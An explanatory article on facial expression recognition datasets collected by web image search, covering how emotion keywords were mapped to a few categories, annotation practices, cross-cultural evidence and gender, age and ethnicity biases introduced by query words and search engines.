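# Facial expression datasets scraped from the web and their problems of labelling, demographic bias and validity

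## What web-scraped expression datasets are and where they came from

Facial expression recognition (FER) software assigns an image of a face to an expression or emotion category. It is trained on pictures of faces that people have already labelled "happy", "angry", "afraid" and so on. Since 2013, researchers have taken many of those pictures from the web. They type emotion words into an image search engine, often with a word for gender, age or ethnicity, download the results, and sort the faces into about seven categories. Well-known datasets made this way include FER2013, FER-Wild and AffectNet. EmotioNet, ExpW and RAF-DB date from the same years.

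A facial expression recognition (FER) system finds the face in a photograph or video frame, then crops and resizes it to a fixed format. A neural network computes a score for each expression category from the pixel values, and the system outputs the category with the highest score. A model trained on FER2013, which contains greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels, computes seven scores from 2,304 brightness values. Such a system has no information about the occasion, the words spoken or the person's usual manner.

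### Expression, perceived emotion and felt emotion

In this field, the word "emotion" can refer to three things. The *expression* is the visible configuration of a face, whatever the person feels. *Perceived emotion* is the emotion an observer attributes to the face. *Felt emotion* is the emotion the person had at the time of the photo. For example, a tennis player who has just won a final may be overjoyed but have a lowered brow, a wide-open mouth and bared teeth. Many people who saw only the face, without the racket or the crowd, would probably perceive anger.

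A dataset of downloaded pictures can record people's expressions and how observers interpret them, but not what the people felt, because nobody asked them. *RAF-AU Database* (2020) gives this as the reason for relying on crowds of observers. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses "FER" only for recognising the displayed expression, and "facial affect recognition" for inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion, pain or depression. The category names blur this distinction, since "anger" can mean a type of face, an observer's judgement or a feeling. How well a face reveals a feeling is a separate dispute.

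Three schemes for describing faces are in common use. The *basic categories* go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere recognise a small set of emotions from the face. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual list: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Dataset makers generally add neutral and sometimes contempt.

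*Valence and arousal* replace the list with two scales, one from negative to positive and one from calm to excited, each usually running from −1 to 1. Excitement and relaxation both have positive valence but differ greatly in arousal. The scales can capture small differences that a list of six words cannot, but annotators need training to use them, which kept such datasets small for a long time.

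*Action units* (AUs) describe only movement. The Facial Action Coding System numbers each visible facial movement: AU1 is the raised inner brow, AU4 the lowered brow and AU12 the pulled-up lip corner. Inferring an emotion from these movements requires a separate rule, and the rules vary. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) cites a scheme in which AU12 with AU6, the raised cheek, is a sign of happiness. *EmotioNet Challenge* (Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) instead uses AU12 with AU25, parted lips, as its prototype for "happy". A closed-mouth smile that raises the cheeks would therefore count as happy under the first rule but not the second.

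### From the laboratory to the web

The early datasets were made in laboratories. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, recount that ten Japanese women performed six expressions on request for JAFFE in the late 1990s. The Cohn-Kanade dataset used the same method with more people, and its extended version, CK+, has 593 short sequences from 123 subjects. The advantage of this method is that the pictures are clean and the experimenter knows which expression each performer was trying to make.

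The drawbacks were that lighting, camera angle and background hardly changed between pictures, and that posed expressions can differ from unposed ones in configuration, intensity and timing. Taking more pictures of the same people did little to help. Mollahosseini, Hassani and colleagues (2016), in *Facial Expression Recognition from World Wild Web*, cite the MultiPIE collection, which has around 750,000 images but only 337 subjects. About 348,000 of those images are neutral, and none shows anger, fear or sadness. Other groups filmed unposed reactions (the DISFA dataset has 27 people watching a four-minute video) or cut clips from feature films, but those datasets were also small.

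The shortage became pressing with deep neural networks, which learn their own features from the pixels and need far more examples than older systems that relied on features designed by engineers. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, introduced FER2013 for a contest comparing the two approaches. They wanted a completely new dataset because researchers who repeatedly test on the same benchmark end up fitting their methods to it. Fifty-six teams entered, and the top three all used convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images. The winner reached 71.2% accuracy. The best entry with hand-designed features came fourth at 67.5%, a gap the organisers did not consider extreme.

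Li, Deng and Du (2017) showed how poorly laboratory and web faces match in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*. They trained a conventional classifier on the laboratory dataset CK+ and tested it on RAF-DB, their own collection of web photographs, then did the reverse, with RAF-DB cut down to a comparable size. The classifier averaged 39% over six categories when trained on CK+ and tested on RAF-DB, and 62% in the opposite direction. Guessing would give about 17%. Li and colleagues took the difference as evidence that web images are more varied and make better training material. Some of the difference may arise because CK+ is an easier test, with frontal faces and deliberately clear expressions.

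The new images came with an assumption that the expressions in them were spontaneous. *From Facial Expression Recognition to Interpersonal Relation Prediction* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2016) compared the datasets of the day and listed the laboratory sets as "posed" and the others as "natural", including one whose frames come from films and so show actors. The usual phrase for such images, *in the wild*, means only that they come from outside the laboratory. Khan and Stinson knew of no audit before their own that had checked whether the expressions were spontaneous.

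### Six datasets compared

To build EmotioNet, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2016) downloaded a million images using emotion keywords from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and assigned most of the labels with their own software.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Source | Categories | Annotators per image | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | 2013 | 35,887 | Google image search | Six basic, neutral | Not stated | Goodfellow and colleagues |
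| EmotioNet | 2016 | About 1,000,000 | Web images found with WordNet keywords | Action units; 16 basic and compound emotions in the 2017 challenge | None for about 950,000 (software); expert coders for 50,000, number per image not stated | Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues; Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues |
| FER-Wild | 2016 | 24,000 | Google, Bing, Yahoo | Six basic, neutral | 2 | Mollahosseini and colleagues |
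| ExpW | 2016 | 91,793 | Google image search | Six basic, neutral | Not stated | Zhang and colleagues |
| AffectNet | 2017 | Over 1,000,000, of which about 450,000 labelled by hand | Google, Bing, Yahoo | Six basic, neutral, contempt; valence and arousal | 1 (2 for 36,000 images) | Mollahosseini and colleagues |
| RAF-DB | 2017 | 29,672 | Flickr | Six basic, neutral; compound emotions | About 40 | Li and colleagues |

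Some of these collections have fewer images with a basic expression label than their headline counts imply. Of AffectNet's hand-labelled images, nearly 89,000 contained no usable face, and about 48,000 more fitted none of the categories or left the annotator uncertain. That leaves about 319,000 with one of the eight expression labels. Only 15,339 of RAF-DB's images have a single basic label. The reduction is largest for EmotioNet. *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), a survey by Li and Deng, lists 2,478 of its images as available with expression labels. For training a model on basic categories, the "million-image" EmotioNet was therefore smaller than FER2013.

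Larger datasets also tend to be labelled less carefully. RAF-DB has about forty judgments per picture, while most pictures in the larger AffectNet were each labelled by only one person, which Mollahosseini and colleagues attributed to limited time and budget.

### From search query to trained model

Details differ, but the makers of these datasets followed much the same course.

1. **Query.** Researchers compile search phrases around emotion words. AffectNet's include "joyful girl" and "furious young lady". For FER2013 the starting point was 184 emotion-related keywords, which grew to nearly 600 phrases once the researchers had added words for gender, age or ethnicity. The ExpW team added occupations such as "teacher" and "lawyer".
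2. **Retrieval.** A program submits the phrases and saves the top results: the first 1,000 images per phrase for FER2013, the first 200 addresses for FER-Wild. Which faces can enter the dataset at all now depends on how the search engine ranks pictures and on the words that stand near them on the web.
3. **Face detection.** Software draws a box around each face and often marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Pictures in which it finds no face drop out. FER-Wild began with 258,140 addresses, of which 201,932 still led to an image; 119,481 images survived the search for a face and its landmarks, and the team gave 24,000 of them to annotators.
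4. **Labelling.** Annotators look at the cropped face and confirm, reject or replace the emotion that the search phrase implied. In FER2013 they mainly weeded out wrong images, and the organisers then mapped the keywords onto seven categories.
5. **Training.** The network computes its scores for an image, an algorithm compares them with the label, and small changes to the network's internal weights reduce the mismatch. This repeats over the whole training set, usually many times. The developers hold some labelled images back and report accuracy as the share of these on which output and label agree.

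The held-back images normally come from the same searches as the training images, and their labels from the same annotators. High accuracy on the held-back images therefore means that the model reproduces the dataset's labels on new pictures from the same source. If annotators consistently make a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will get a higher accuracy score.

### Present use

FER2013 was created as a new test that nobody could have prepared for, and twelve years later it is a routine benchmark. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) used 28,709 of its images for training and 7,178 for testing, and listed mislabelling, low resolution and a shortage of disgust faces among FER2013's drawbacks. *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025) took both its training and test images from RAF-DB. Research on bias uses the same datasets. *Faces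 of Fairness* (2025) trained and evaluated models on AffectNet, FER2013, RAF-DB and ExpW, which were chosen partly for their popularity.

Toolkits are better evidence than individual papers of how widely a dataset is used, because other scientists install them ready-made and inherit training data they didn't choose. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the current academic toolkits. The expression modules of Py-Feat, LibreFace, OpenFace 3.0 and Behaviour4All were all trained on AffectNet. Behaviour4All also uses RAF-DB, and LibreFace starts from a network pre-trained on EmotioNet. OpenAHBU is itself a toolkit, released in November 2026, and combines 28 datasets across its functions, including AffectNet. Its modules for pain, depression and apparent personality (the traits that observers ascribe to someone in a 15-second video) can take the expression module's predictions as an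 additional input. A label that one annotator in Denver chose for an image from a web search may therefore have some influence on an estimate of how depressed a stranger is.

Multimodal language models, which accept images along with text, have changed the form of the output more than the data behind it. Such a model converts an image of a face into the same kind of internal representation it uses for words, and the user asks about the face in ordinary language. The reply can be a category, a valence score or a paragraph of explanation. Wu and colleagues, in their survey of these systems, treat facial expression recognition as one of seven families of tasks and include RAF-DB and AffectNet among the field's datasets. Georgiou and colleagues describe one such model, FaceLLM, and its use for expression recognition on the same two datasets.

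Habit explains part of this persistence, but there is also a good technical argument for it. In *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) converted 24 datasets to a common format, trained two recent network designs on them, and tested the models across datasets. They measured generalisation by a model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, on all the datasets it was not trained on. Large automatically collected sets such as AffectNet and FER2013 tended to do better than controlled ones, despite noisier labels and demographic bias. Scraped images are therefore often the safer choice for a developer who must choose one dataset. However, the comparison treats the labels of the other datasets as correct, so it cannot show that a model has become any better at recognising what people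 feel.

Georgiou and colleagues list applications in human–robot interaction, games, advertising, e-learning, driver monitoring, clinical assessment of pain, depression and autism, and security, including surveillance and lie detection. It is harder to establish how many systems in use were trained on web-scraped faces. In the OpenAHBU paper, Wu and colleagues name three commercial products, AFFDEX 2.0, FACET and FaceReader, which were all trained on private data.

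## How emotion words become a handful of categories

Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville created FER2013 by searching for images with 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged". Human labellers removed incorrect images and some duplicates, and corrected the cropping. Mehdi Mirza and Ian Goodfellow then prepared a subset of the images for the contest and mapped the keywords onto seven categories. They took these categories from the Toronto Face Database, a 2010 collection, rather than deriving them from the keywords.

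Goodfellow and colleagues mention the mapping from search keywords to emotion categories in half a sentence and print no table of it. The contest files do not contain it either. According to a copy of the contest's description on DagsHub, a dataset-hosting site, each row of the training file holds a code from 0 to 6 and a string of pixel values, with no column for the keyword. A user who finds an odd face under "fear" therefore cannot tell whether it came from a search for terrified people or for nervous ones.

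The labellers checked the images before Mirza and Goodfellow mapped the emotion words to categories. The labellers were therefore presumably judging whether a face looked blissful, and the label "happiness" came only from the mapping.

In mathematical terms, the mapping is a many-to-one function $f$ from keywords to categories. It gives each keyword exactly one category, and on average about 26 keywords share each category, so nobody can work backwards from category to keyword. The function also determines what the faces in a category look like. If $n_k$ images survive for keyword $k$, and category $c$ has $N_c$ images in total, the faces in that category have the distribution

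$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{k:\, f(k)=c} \frac{n_k}{N_c}\; p(x \mid k).$$

Each category mixes the faces found for its keywords, weighted by how many images each keyword contributed. If "sadness" has twelve words for grief and one for disappointment, it will be mostly grieving faces. That balance depends on how many English words there are for each feeling, what the search engine returns and which images the labellers reject, and it may not match how often people look disappointed. FER2013 ended up with 547 images of disgust, fewer than the 1,000 results its makers kept for a single search phrase.

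### Words that fit and words that do not

Since the real mapping is missing, one can only infer how particular words would have to fit into seven categories. "Furious" fits easily under anger with "enraged" and "irritated", and only the intensity is lost. "Amazed" goes under surprise, which hides whether the surprise was pleasant. "Nervous" is closest to fear, although someone waiting for an exam result may look very different from someone backing away from a dog.

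"Bored", "ashamed" and "seductive" have no obvious category. One option is to put each word in the nearest category. Boredom might become neutral or sadness, shame might become sadness, and a seductive look might become happiness if there is a slight smile. The other option is to drop the word and its pictures, which leaves such faces out of the training data. Mirza and Goodfellow used only a subset of the images, so they may have dropped some words.

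Besides the basic categories, FER-Wild and AffectNet included a class called "None" for faces that showed some other state: sleepy, bored, tired, seducing, confused, ashamed or focused. Annotators put 35,322 AffectNet images in this class, more than in any expression category except happy and neutral, and nearly twice as many as in fear, disgust and contempt together.

FER-Wild has only 403 such images out of 24,000, a much smaller share, although the definition was almost the same. Part of the gap probably comes from how the FER-Wild team settled disagreements. If either annotator had chosen the query emotion, the image got that label, and "None" was never a query emotion.

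"None" is a leftover class whose members have little in common, and annotators found it hard to agree on. Mollahosseini and colleagues had two people label the same AffectNet images. When one chose "None", the other agreed in only 9.6% of cases and more often chose neutral (22.6%), anger (16.9%), sadness (14.5%) or happiness (12.0%). Mollahosseini and colleagues think that these faces show very subtle emotions, which are easy to confuse with those in the named categories.

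Mollahosseini and colleagues used only the six basic expressions and neutral in their experiments with FER-Wild. A model with those seven outputs has no "none of these" option, so it must assign one of the seven labels even to a bored student's face. The spread of the second annotators' choices gives some idea of how arbitrary that label can be. AffectNet's valence and arousal scores are a partial remedy, because annotators could give them to "None" images too.

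### What the word next to a picture describes

The mapping assumes that the emotion word describes the face, but on a web page it may describe something else. In "furious toddler", the word probably refers to the child's expression. In "joyful reunion", it refers to the event, and the two people in the photo may both be crying. In "disgusting hypocrite", it expresses the caption writer's opinion of a politician who is smiling. A search engine that matches words to nearby pictures can return all three kinds of image.

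This may partly explain why FER-Wild's searches for disgust returned about twice as many happy faces as disgusted ones. Mollahosseini and colleagues also note that people prefer to publish happy or neutral pictures, which web users may then associate with disgust or fear. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes the emotion of the person pictured from that of the viewer. An athlete who has just lost looks sad, but the photo may delight a fan of the other team.

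Words with several meanings add another problem. Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues took EmotioNet's keywords from WordNet, using all 421 concepts listed under "feeling". The list includes "shadow" (a premonition), "stomach" (an appetite for something), "pet" (a fit of sulking) and "electricity" (excitement in a crowd). WordNet separates these senses from the ordinary ones, but a search engine receives only the spelling. Other entries, such as "nationalism", "Anglophobia" and "misogamy" (hatred of marriage), are attitudes with no obvious facial expression. The team discarded drawings, pornography and images without a face, but a portrait unrelated to the keyword could still pass.

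### Translating the queries

AffectNet began with about 362 English search phrases, such as "astonished senior", and translated them into Spanish, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Farsi. Direct translations did not reliably bring up the intended emotions, because languages divide emotions differently and use different phrases for them. For example, a dictionary may translate "angry" as the German "böse", but "ein böser Mann" means "a wicked man", and a search for it could well return pictures of film villains.

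The team therefore gave the English list to native speakers of the other languages who were also proficient in English. These speakers wrote their own queries for each emotion and looked at the results. A good query returned a high percentage of human faces showing the intended emotion, rather than drawings, graphics or objects. The final list had 1,250 queries across the six languages. To keep out pictures without people, the team also excluded results that matched words such as "cartoon" and "birthday". Excluding "birthday" probably also removed some pictures of real people enjoying themselves.

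Choosing queries in this way could favour stereotyped expressions, because an angry face that the native speaker does not recognise as angry counts against the query that found it, just as a cartoon would. Suppose one Farsi phrase for an angry man returns mostly bared teeth and lowered brows, while another returns a mixture that includes men whose anger shows only as a fixed stare. If the native speaker takes some of these men for neutral, the first phrase scores higher and is kept.

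The effect may have been limited, since many of the results that the native speakers wanted to avoid were not faces. The selection was also far from strict in practice, because for every emotion except happiness, fewer than one in five of the images later received the intended label. Mollahosseini and colleagues did not compare the queries they kept with those they rejected, so the size of the effect is unknown. One way to measure it would be to code the action units in both sets of results.

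### Are the same expressions shared across cultures?

*Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Srinivasan and Martinez, 2018) used the same kind of search to study people rather than to train a model. Professional translators put 821 English words for feelings, taken from WordNet, into Spanish, Mandarin Chinese, Farsi and Russian. Search engines in 31 countries returned about 7.2 million images of faces. Software then recorded which of 14 action units were active in each face, which allows $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible combinations.

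Srinivasan and Martinez counted a combination as cross-cultural if it appeared in at least 100 images in each of the five language groups. Only 35 combinations met this condition. Another eight reached 100 images in some groups but not all, and seven of them did so in the English-language group. Raising the threshold above 100 hardly changed the number of combinations.

In a second experiment, 150 online participants, 30 in each of five languages, looked at 50 examples of each of the 35 expressions and described the emotion in one to three words of their own. For 34 of the 35, the most common answer was the same in every language, but the strength of agreement varied widely. For a lowered brow alone, the top answer, "sadness", made up only about 22% of responses. Participants agreed more on whether an expression was positive or negative, and hardly at all on arousal.

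These results show that similar faces appear near emotion words in several languages, and that internet users in those countries often give the faces the same general name. It is harder to conclude from the results that the expressions are universal.

The figure of 35 pools all the search words, so it does not link particular words to particular faces. The five searches were not fully independent either. All the words started from an English list, so a feeling with no English name could enter only by accident, and the same film stills, advertisements and agency photos may appear on websites in many languages. The participants were also online, and may have learned to read faces partly from the same media.

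The agreement in the second experiment also depends partly on merging. If one participant wrote "outrage" and another "anger", Srinivasan and Martinez counted both as "anger", because WordNet places outrage under anger. This is another many-to-one mapping, but it follows a published rule. Merging makes sense for testing whether people agree on broad categories, but it can't show whether they agree on anything finer.

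The absence of an expression also does not prove that people don't make it. The 35 expressions include 17 that participants called happiness and only one that they called disgust. People may really have more ways of looking happy, but they also publish far more happy pictures, and an expression that is rarely photographed will not reach 100 images in every language.

Srinivasan and Martinez tried to avoid the limits of web photos by searching 10,000 hours of YouTube documentaries, interviews and debates, and found all 43 combinations several times. The expressions are therefore unlikely to exist only in posed photographs. But a few instances of each in over a billion frames do not show how common they are.

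Stronger evidence on universality would have to come from people with little exposure to the same pictures. In the best-known study of this kind, Fore people in Papua New Guinea matched photographs of faces to six emotion labels. *Bridging the Gap Between Automated and Human Facial Emotion Perception* (2022) cites this study as support for basic emotions, but adds that analyses of the many cross-cultural studies have found variation as well as consistency.

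### Labels from facial movements

EmotioNet used keywords only to find images, not to assign emotion categories. Software then detected which action units (AUs) were active in each face, and a table of rules turned certain combinations into 23 basic or compound emotions. For example, a face with AU1, AU2, AU12 and AU25 (raised brows, pulled-up lip corners and parted lips) counts as "happily surprised". A face that matches none of the patterns gets no emotion label, so a bored face does not have to be labelled as sad.

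The advantage is that the rule is public and the same for every image. A picture from a search for "stomach" does no harm if the software reads the face correctly. But the software makes mistakes, and each rule needs several detections to be right at once. Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues reported that their detector was about 80% accurate, and noted that this figure excluded false negatives. If each of four detections were right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right for only about 41% of images. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are unlikely to be independent.

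The choice of scheme can also change which emotions seem common. EmotioNet's rules label over 78,000 of its million images as angry and about 76,000 as "sadly disgusted". Human annotators labelled only 5,264 faces as disgusted among about 450,000 AffectNet images. The datasets come from different searches, so their figures need not match, but a gap this large suggests that EmotioNet's rules label faces as disgusted when most people would not.

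### Labels that people can tell apart by eye

Kosti and colleagues kept words as labels but used more of them. For EMOTIC, they collected about 400 emotion words from dictionaries and psychology books and grouped those with similar meanings. They then settled on 26 categories using "visual separability", keeping two words together if an observer could not always tell them apart in a single picture of a person in a scene. This put "rage", "furious" and "resentful" under anger. The definitions are published, so anyone can check and dispute the groupings. One strange example is "yearning", which covers jealousy, envy and lust.

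EMOTIC's annotators could choose several categories for the same person and saw the whole scene, and both facts matter when comparing it with FER datasets. More than a quarter of the people in EMOTIC have a partly hidden or very low-resolution face, so annotators may have based a label such as "disconnection" on posture or surroundings. People may be unable to tell some categories apart from a cropped face, even if they can do so from the full photograph.

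Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic-Rich Facial Emotional Expression Recognition*, went further and merged hardly any words. Their dataset, Emo135, uses 135 English words from an earlier psychological study in which 112 people judged how clearly each word named an emotion. Chen and colleagues searched the web for each word and kept it as the label. Their argument against merging is that amazement and astonishment both count as surprise, but amazement is positive and close to happiness, while astonishment is more negative and close to fear. WordNet, however, treats the two words as synonyms, and EmotioNet's list of concepts combines them in a single entry.

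The schemes treat the same words very differently:

| Word | AffectNet | EMOTIC | Emo135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | Anger | Anger | Fury, separate from anger, rage, wrath and outrage |
| Amazed | Probably surprise | Probably surprise | Amazement, separate from astonishment and surprise |
| Nervous | Not specified; fear is closest | Disquietment | Nervousness, separate from anxiety and worry |
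| Bored | None | Disconnection | No category |
| Ashamed | None | Embarrassment | Shame, separate from embarrassment |
| Seductive | None | Not specified; yearning is closest | Not specified; lust or attraction is closest |

Even 135 categories leave out boredom, because the word is not on the psychologists' list. A dataset with a longer list can therefore still lack states that a particular application needs.

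To test the labels, Chen and colleagues showed 62 people a sample of 11,217 images, each with its emotion word. On average, participants accepted the word as a faithful description in 81.2% of ratings, preferred a similar word in 12.9%, and preferred a dissimilar one in 5.9%. Acceptance was only 41.8% for pride, and below 50% for annoyance, humiliation and suffering.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters saw the word first. Someone may accept "astonishment" for a face they would have called "amazement" if asked to name the emotion. Cleaning the data also contributed to this result. For each word, an algorithm removed faces that differed too much from their nearest neighbours, about 31% of the images. This probably removed many bad pictures, but it may also have removed unusual expressions of the emotion, leaving faces for each word that are more alike than those on the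 web.

### Few categories or many

Low agreement among annotators is one reason to use few categories. In EMOTIC, Fleiss' kappa averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kosti and colleagues regard this as significant agreement for such a subjective task, but it is far from perfect. Having many categories also lowers a model's measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues' model picked the right word out of 135 for 28.3% of the test images. Guessing would give less than 1%, and the right word was among the model's top five for 66.4%, so many of the errors were probably confusions between near-synonyms. Separating fury from wrath adds errors but no useful information for a user who only wants to know whether a face looks angry.

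The other reason for merging keywords is to have enough images in each category. FER2013's 35,887 images would average about 195 per keyword across 184 keywords, compared with about 5,100 per category across seven. Rare states are hard to learn even in larger datasets. On EMOTIC, the best model reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks the right images first, with a maximum of 100) of 87.5 for engagement but only 3.2 for embarrassment. Part of that gap reflects how much more common engagement is in the data.

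Using only a few categories is hardest to justify when they leave out a state the application needs to recognise. A system for online teaching may need to recognise boredom or confusion, but a model with seven basic categories has no output for either, however accurate it is on its own test set. Broad categories also combine faces that have little in common. Srinivasan and Martinez's participants used "happiness" for 17 different combinations of facial movements, and a model has to learn a single label for all of them.

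The best number of categories therefore depends on what each user needs the images for, which is a good reason to keep the original words in the files even when a model will use only a few categories. *Learning Visual Emotion Representations from Web Data* takes this approach with StockEmotion, a collection of more than a million web images labelled with 690 emotion tags. Tags like these can still be wrong about the face, but users can merge them later, while splitting a merged category requires labelling the images again. Carrier and Courville must have had a keyword for every image they downloaded. Including those keywords as a column in the FER2013 file would have let later users check the mapping, remove doubtful words or draw up different categories.

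## Gender, age and ethnicity words in the search queries

Search queries usually combined an emotion word with another word, often one for gender, age or ethnicity. FER2013 used nearly 600 phrases for 184 emotion keywords, or about three per keyword, which is too few for a balanced design. For example, covering every combination of two genders, three age groups and four ethnicities would take 24 phrases per keyword, or 4,416 in total. Carrier and Courville must have paired each emotion word with only a few group words, and Goodfellow and colleagues do not list the pairs. If "enraged" was paired with "man" more often than "blissful" was, the link between men and anger was already present in the search phrases.

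Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet's English phrases in the same way. Their published examples are "joyful girl", "blissful Spanish man", "furious young lady" and "astonished senior". Each includes an emotion word, but "astonished senior" has no gender word, and only "blissful Spanish man" includes a nationality. If all 362 or so English phrases stayed in the final list of 1,250, the other five languages had about 180 queries each, roughly half as many as English.

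For ExpW, Zhang and colleagues instead added occupations to emotion words such as "excited", "afraid" and "panic".

Dataset makers added these words mainly to collect a wider variety of faces. Mollahosseini and colleagues point out that a system in everyday use will be applied to people of different genders and ethnicities. Extra words also bring in more pictures, since dataset makers keep only a limited number of results per query, but the gain is smaller than the number of queries implies. For FER-Wild, Mollahosseini and colleagues ran 1,250 queries on three search engines and took up to 200 results each time. That could have produced 750,000 image addresses, but they collected 258,140 different ones. Some queries probably returned fewer than 200 results, and many must have returned the same pictures.

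The gender, age and ethnicity words probably widened the range of people in the images. A search for "astonished senior" should find older faces than "astonished" alone, and Microsoft's face software classed 49% of the faces in an AffectNet sample as men. But nobody can tell how much the added words contributed without a second collection made from the emotion words alone.

### What a group word retrieves

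A search for "Spanish man" finds pictures that web pages connect with those words, whether or not they show Spanish men. Writers mostly mention a nationality when it seems worth mentioning. A family photo on a blog in Madrid is unlikely to be captioned "Spanish man", but a British travel article might well use the phrase. The query therefore favours pictures that outsiders chose to represent the group, and the man in them may be an actor from Argentina. The native speakers who checked AffectNet's queries looked for human faces with the right emotion and were not asked to check whether the man was Spanish.

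*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) describes an extreme case of this, called the "sexy construction worker problem". The women in Google Images results for construction workers tended to be sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction.

Kay and colleagues also had to drop several occupations from their study for reasons that apply to ExpW. "Baker" returned people with that surname, "dishwasher" returned machines, and "hairdresser" returned a hairdresser with a client. A search for "excited teacher" can similarly return a classroom in which the excited face belongs to a pupil. This does not affect ExpW's expression labels, because annotators looked at each face, but the person pictured may not have the occupation named in the query.

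When a search phrase leaves out an attribute, as "furious young lady" leaves out ethnicity, that attribute will follow whatever is common among the engine's top results. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measured these defaults in *Perceptions in Pixels*, using real searches by 643 US residents. They removed queries that named a particular person or contained a gender or ethnicity word, sampled 220 of the rest, and had crowd workers describe the people in the top 15 results on Google and Bing.

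Men and women appeared about equally often in the images, but skin tone and age were much less balanced. About two thirds of the images showed people with one of the three lightest tones on a ten-step scale. Between 81% and 87% showed people who looked 40 or younger, compared with about half of the US population, whose median age is 38.9. The age result is more reliable than the skin tone result, because Gleason and colleagues had no population figures for skin tone and the workers who judged it were themselves mostly light-skinned.

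When a query has no gender word, the balance of women and men in the results depends on the search engine. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) searched for "person" on four engines in March 2021. Google returned women and men about equally often, Bing returned roughly twice as many men as women, and the Chinese engine Baidu returned more women than men. AffectNet and FER-Wild used both Google and Bing, so the same query could have returned different gender balances within one dataset.

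Some of the demographic words in the queries are ambiguous. "Spanish" can refer to a nationality, a language or, in loose American usage, an ethnicity. "Lady" suggests manners or class as well as gender, "girl" often means a grown woman, and an American "senior" may be a 17-year-old in the last year of high school. Categories overlap, since a Black Spanish man belongs to two of them. None of the gender words in the published examples covers people who are neither men nor women. These words can add variety to a dataset, but they are a poor basis for comparing groups.

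For FER-Wild, Mollahosseini and colleagues stored each image with the language of its search query and the gender, age and emotion the query was meant to find. This record is useful, and FER2013 users would benefit from a similar one, but the stored gender and age describe the query and may not match the person in the image. Two annotators checked the emotion in each of the 24,000 images they were given, and confirmed it in only about one in eight of the results for disgust. They had no categories for gender or age, so they did not check those words. Anyone who uses the stored values to measure bias in FER-Wild is assuming that the search engines returned people of the requested gender and age.

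### How equal queries can give unequal classes

Searching for men and women equally often may not prevent gender bias in a dataset. Suppose a team downloads 1,000 results for "angry man" and 1,000 for "angry woman", and every result shows one person of the gender searched for. Annotators then label 200 of the men as angry, but only 100 of the women.

| Query | Images | Labelled angry | Given another label |
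|---|---|---|---|
| "angry man" | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| "angry woman" | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The anger class has two men for every woman, even though the queries were balanced. In general, if $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of images retrieved for men and women, and $h_m$ and $h_w$ are the hit rates (the shares that annotators label with the query emotion), the share of men among the hits is

$$\frac{n_m h_m}{n_m h_m + n_w h_w}.$$

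With equal numbers of images, this reduces to $h_m/(h_m+h_w)$, which is two thirds here.

The 2,000 images still contain as many women as men, so counting them would reveal no *representational bias*, meaning unequal numbers of people from different groups. They instead have a *stereotypical bias*, a statistical link between a group and an emotion label. FER2013's labellers rejected wrong images instead of relabelling them, so with their method only the 200 men and 100 women would have remained, and the total would have been unbalanced too.

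The unequal hit rates could have several causes, and the finished dataset would look the same whichever was true. Articles about how people react to women's anger may use the phrase "angry woman" next to a picture of a calm woman. Women may publish fewer pictures in which they look angry. Or annotators may see a lowered brow as anger on a man but as sadness on a woman.

Collecting more search results for the underrepresented group can also unbalance the other classes. With 2,000 results for "angry woman", the team would have 200 angry women to match the 200 angry men, but also 1,800 women with other labels, against 800 men. Since most results of emotion searches are happy or neutral faces, those classes would now have too many women. It is safer to balance the numbers within each class after labelling, though here that would mean discarding 100 of the 200 angry men, a real loss because angry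 faces are scarce in the field.

### Stereotypes in image search

The best-known audits of image search used occupations, social roles and character traits, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether emotion queries produce such unequal hit rates.

In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) audited the search queries that come closest to emotion words. They searched Bing for "person", alone and with each of 68 adjectives such as "intelligent" and "emotional", in four markets (the UK, the US, India and South Africa). They collected up to 1,000 results per search and used image-tagging software to decide whether each photo showed women, men or neither clearly.

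Searches for "person" alone returned at least twice as many photos showing only men as photos showing only women. Adding "emotional", "sensitive", "expressive" or one of nine other traits tended to reverse this, with more photos of women than of men in all four markets. Results for these 12 traits averaged 37% women and 23% men, with the rest mixed or unclear. Results for 17 other traits, including "rational" and "intelligent", averaged 19% women and 38% men.

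The kind of picture also changed. In the UK results for "expressive person", half of the photos of women had tags with a sexual theme, and none of the photos of men did. The list of sexual words included "love", so some of these pictures may not have been sexual, but that word alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The audit's gender results varied by word and country, so they do not show that a search for an "angry person" must return mostly men. "Assertive" and "dominant" returned more women in the US and India, and "hardhearted" did so everywhere except the UK. The software also missed somewhat more women than men, although human annotators who checked the UK results for "person" found a similar two-to-one ratio.

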